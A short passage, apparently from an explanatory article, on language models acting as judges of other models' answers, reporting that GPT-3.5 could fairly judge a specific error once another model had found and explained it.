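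GPT-3.5's success as an adjudicator is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' limit, which applies when the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than the answers it is judging. In Marro and colleagues' experiment, another model had already found and explained the alleged error, and the judge only had to decide whether the objection was right. When they used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to estimate the truth, the eight models' answers were correct 16 to 99 per cent of the time, but their critiques agreed with GPT-5.4 in 88 to 96 per cent of cases. A model that seldom solves such problems can therefore judge a specific mistake fairly well, as long as another system can find it.
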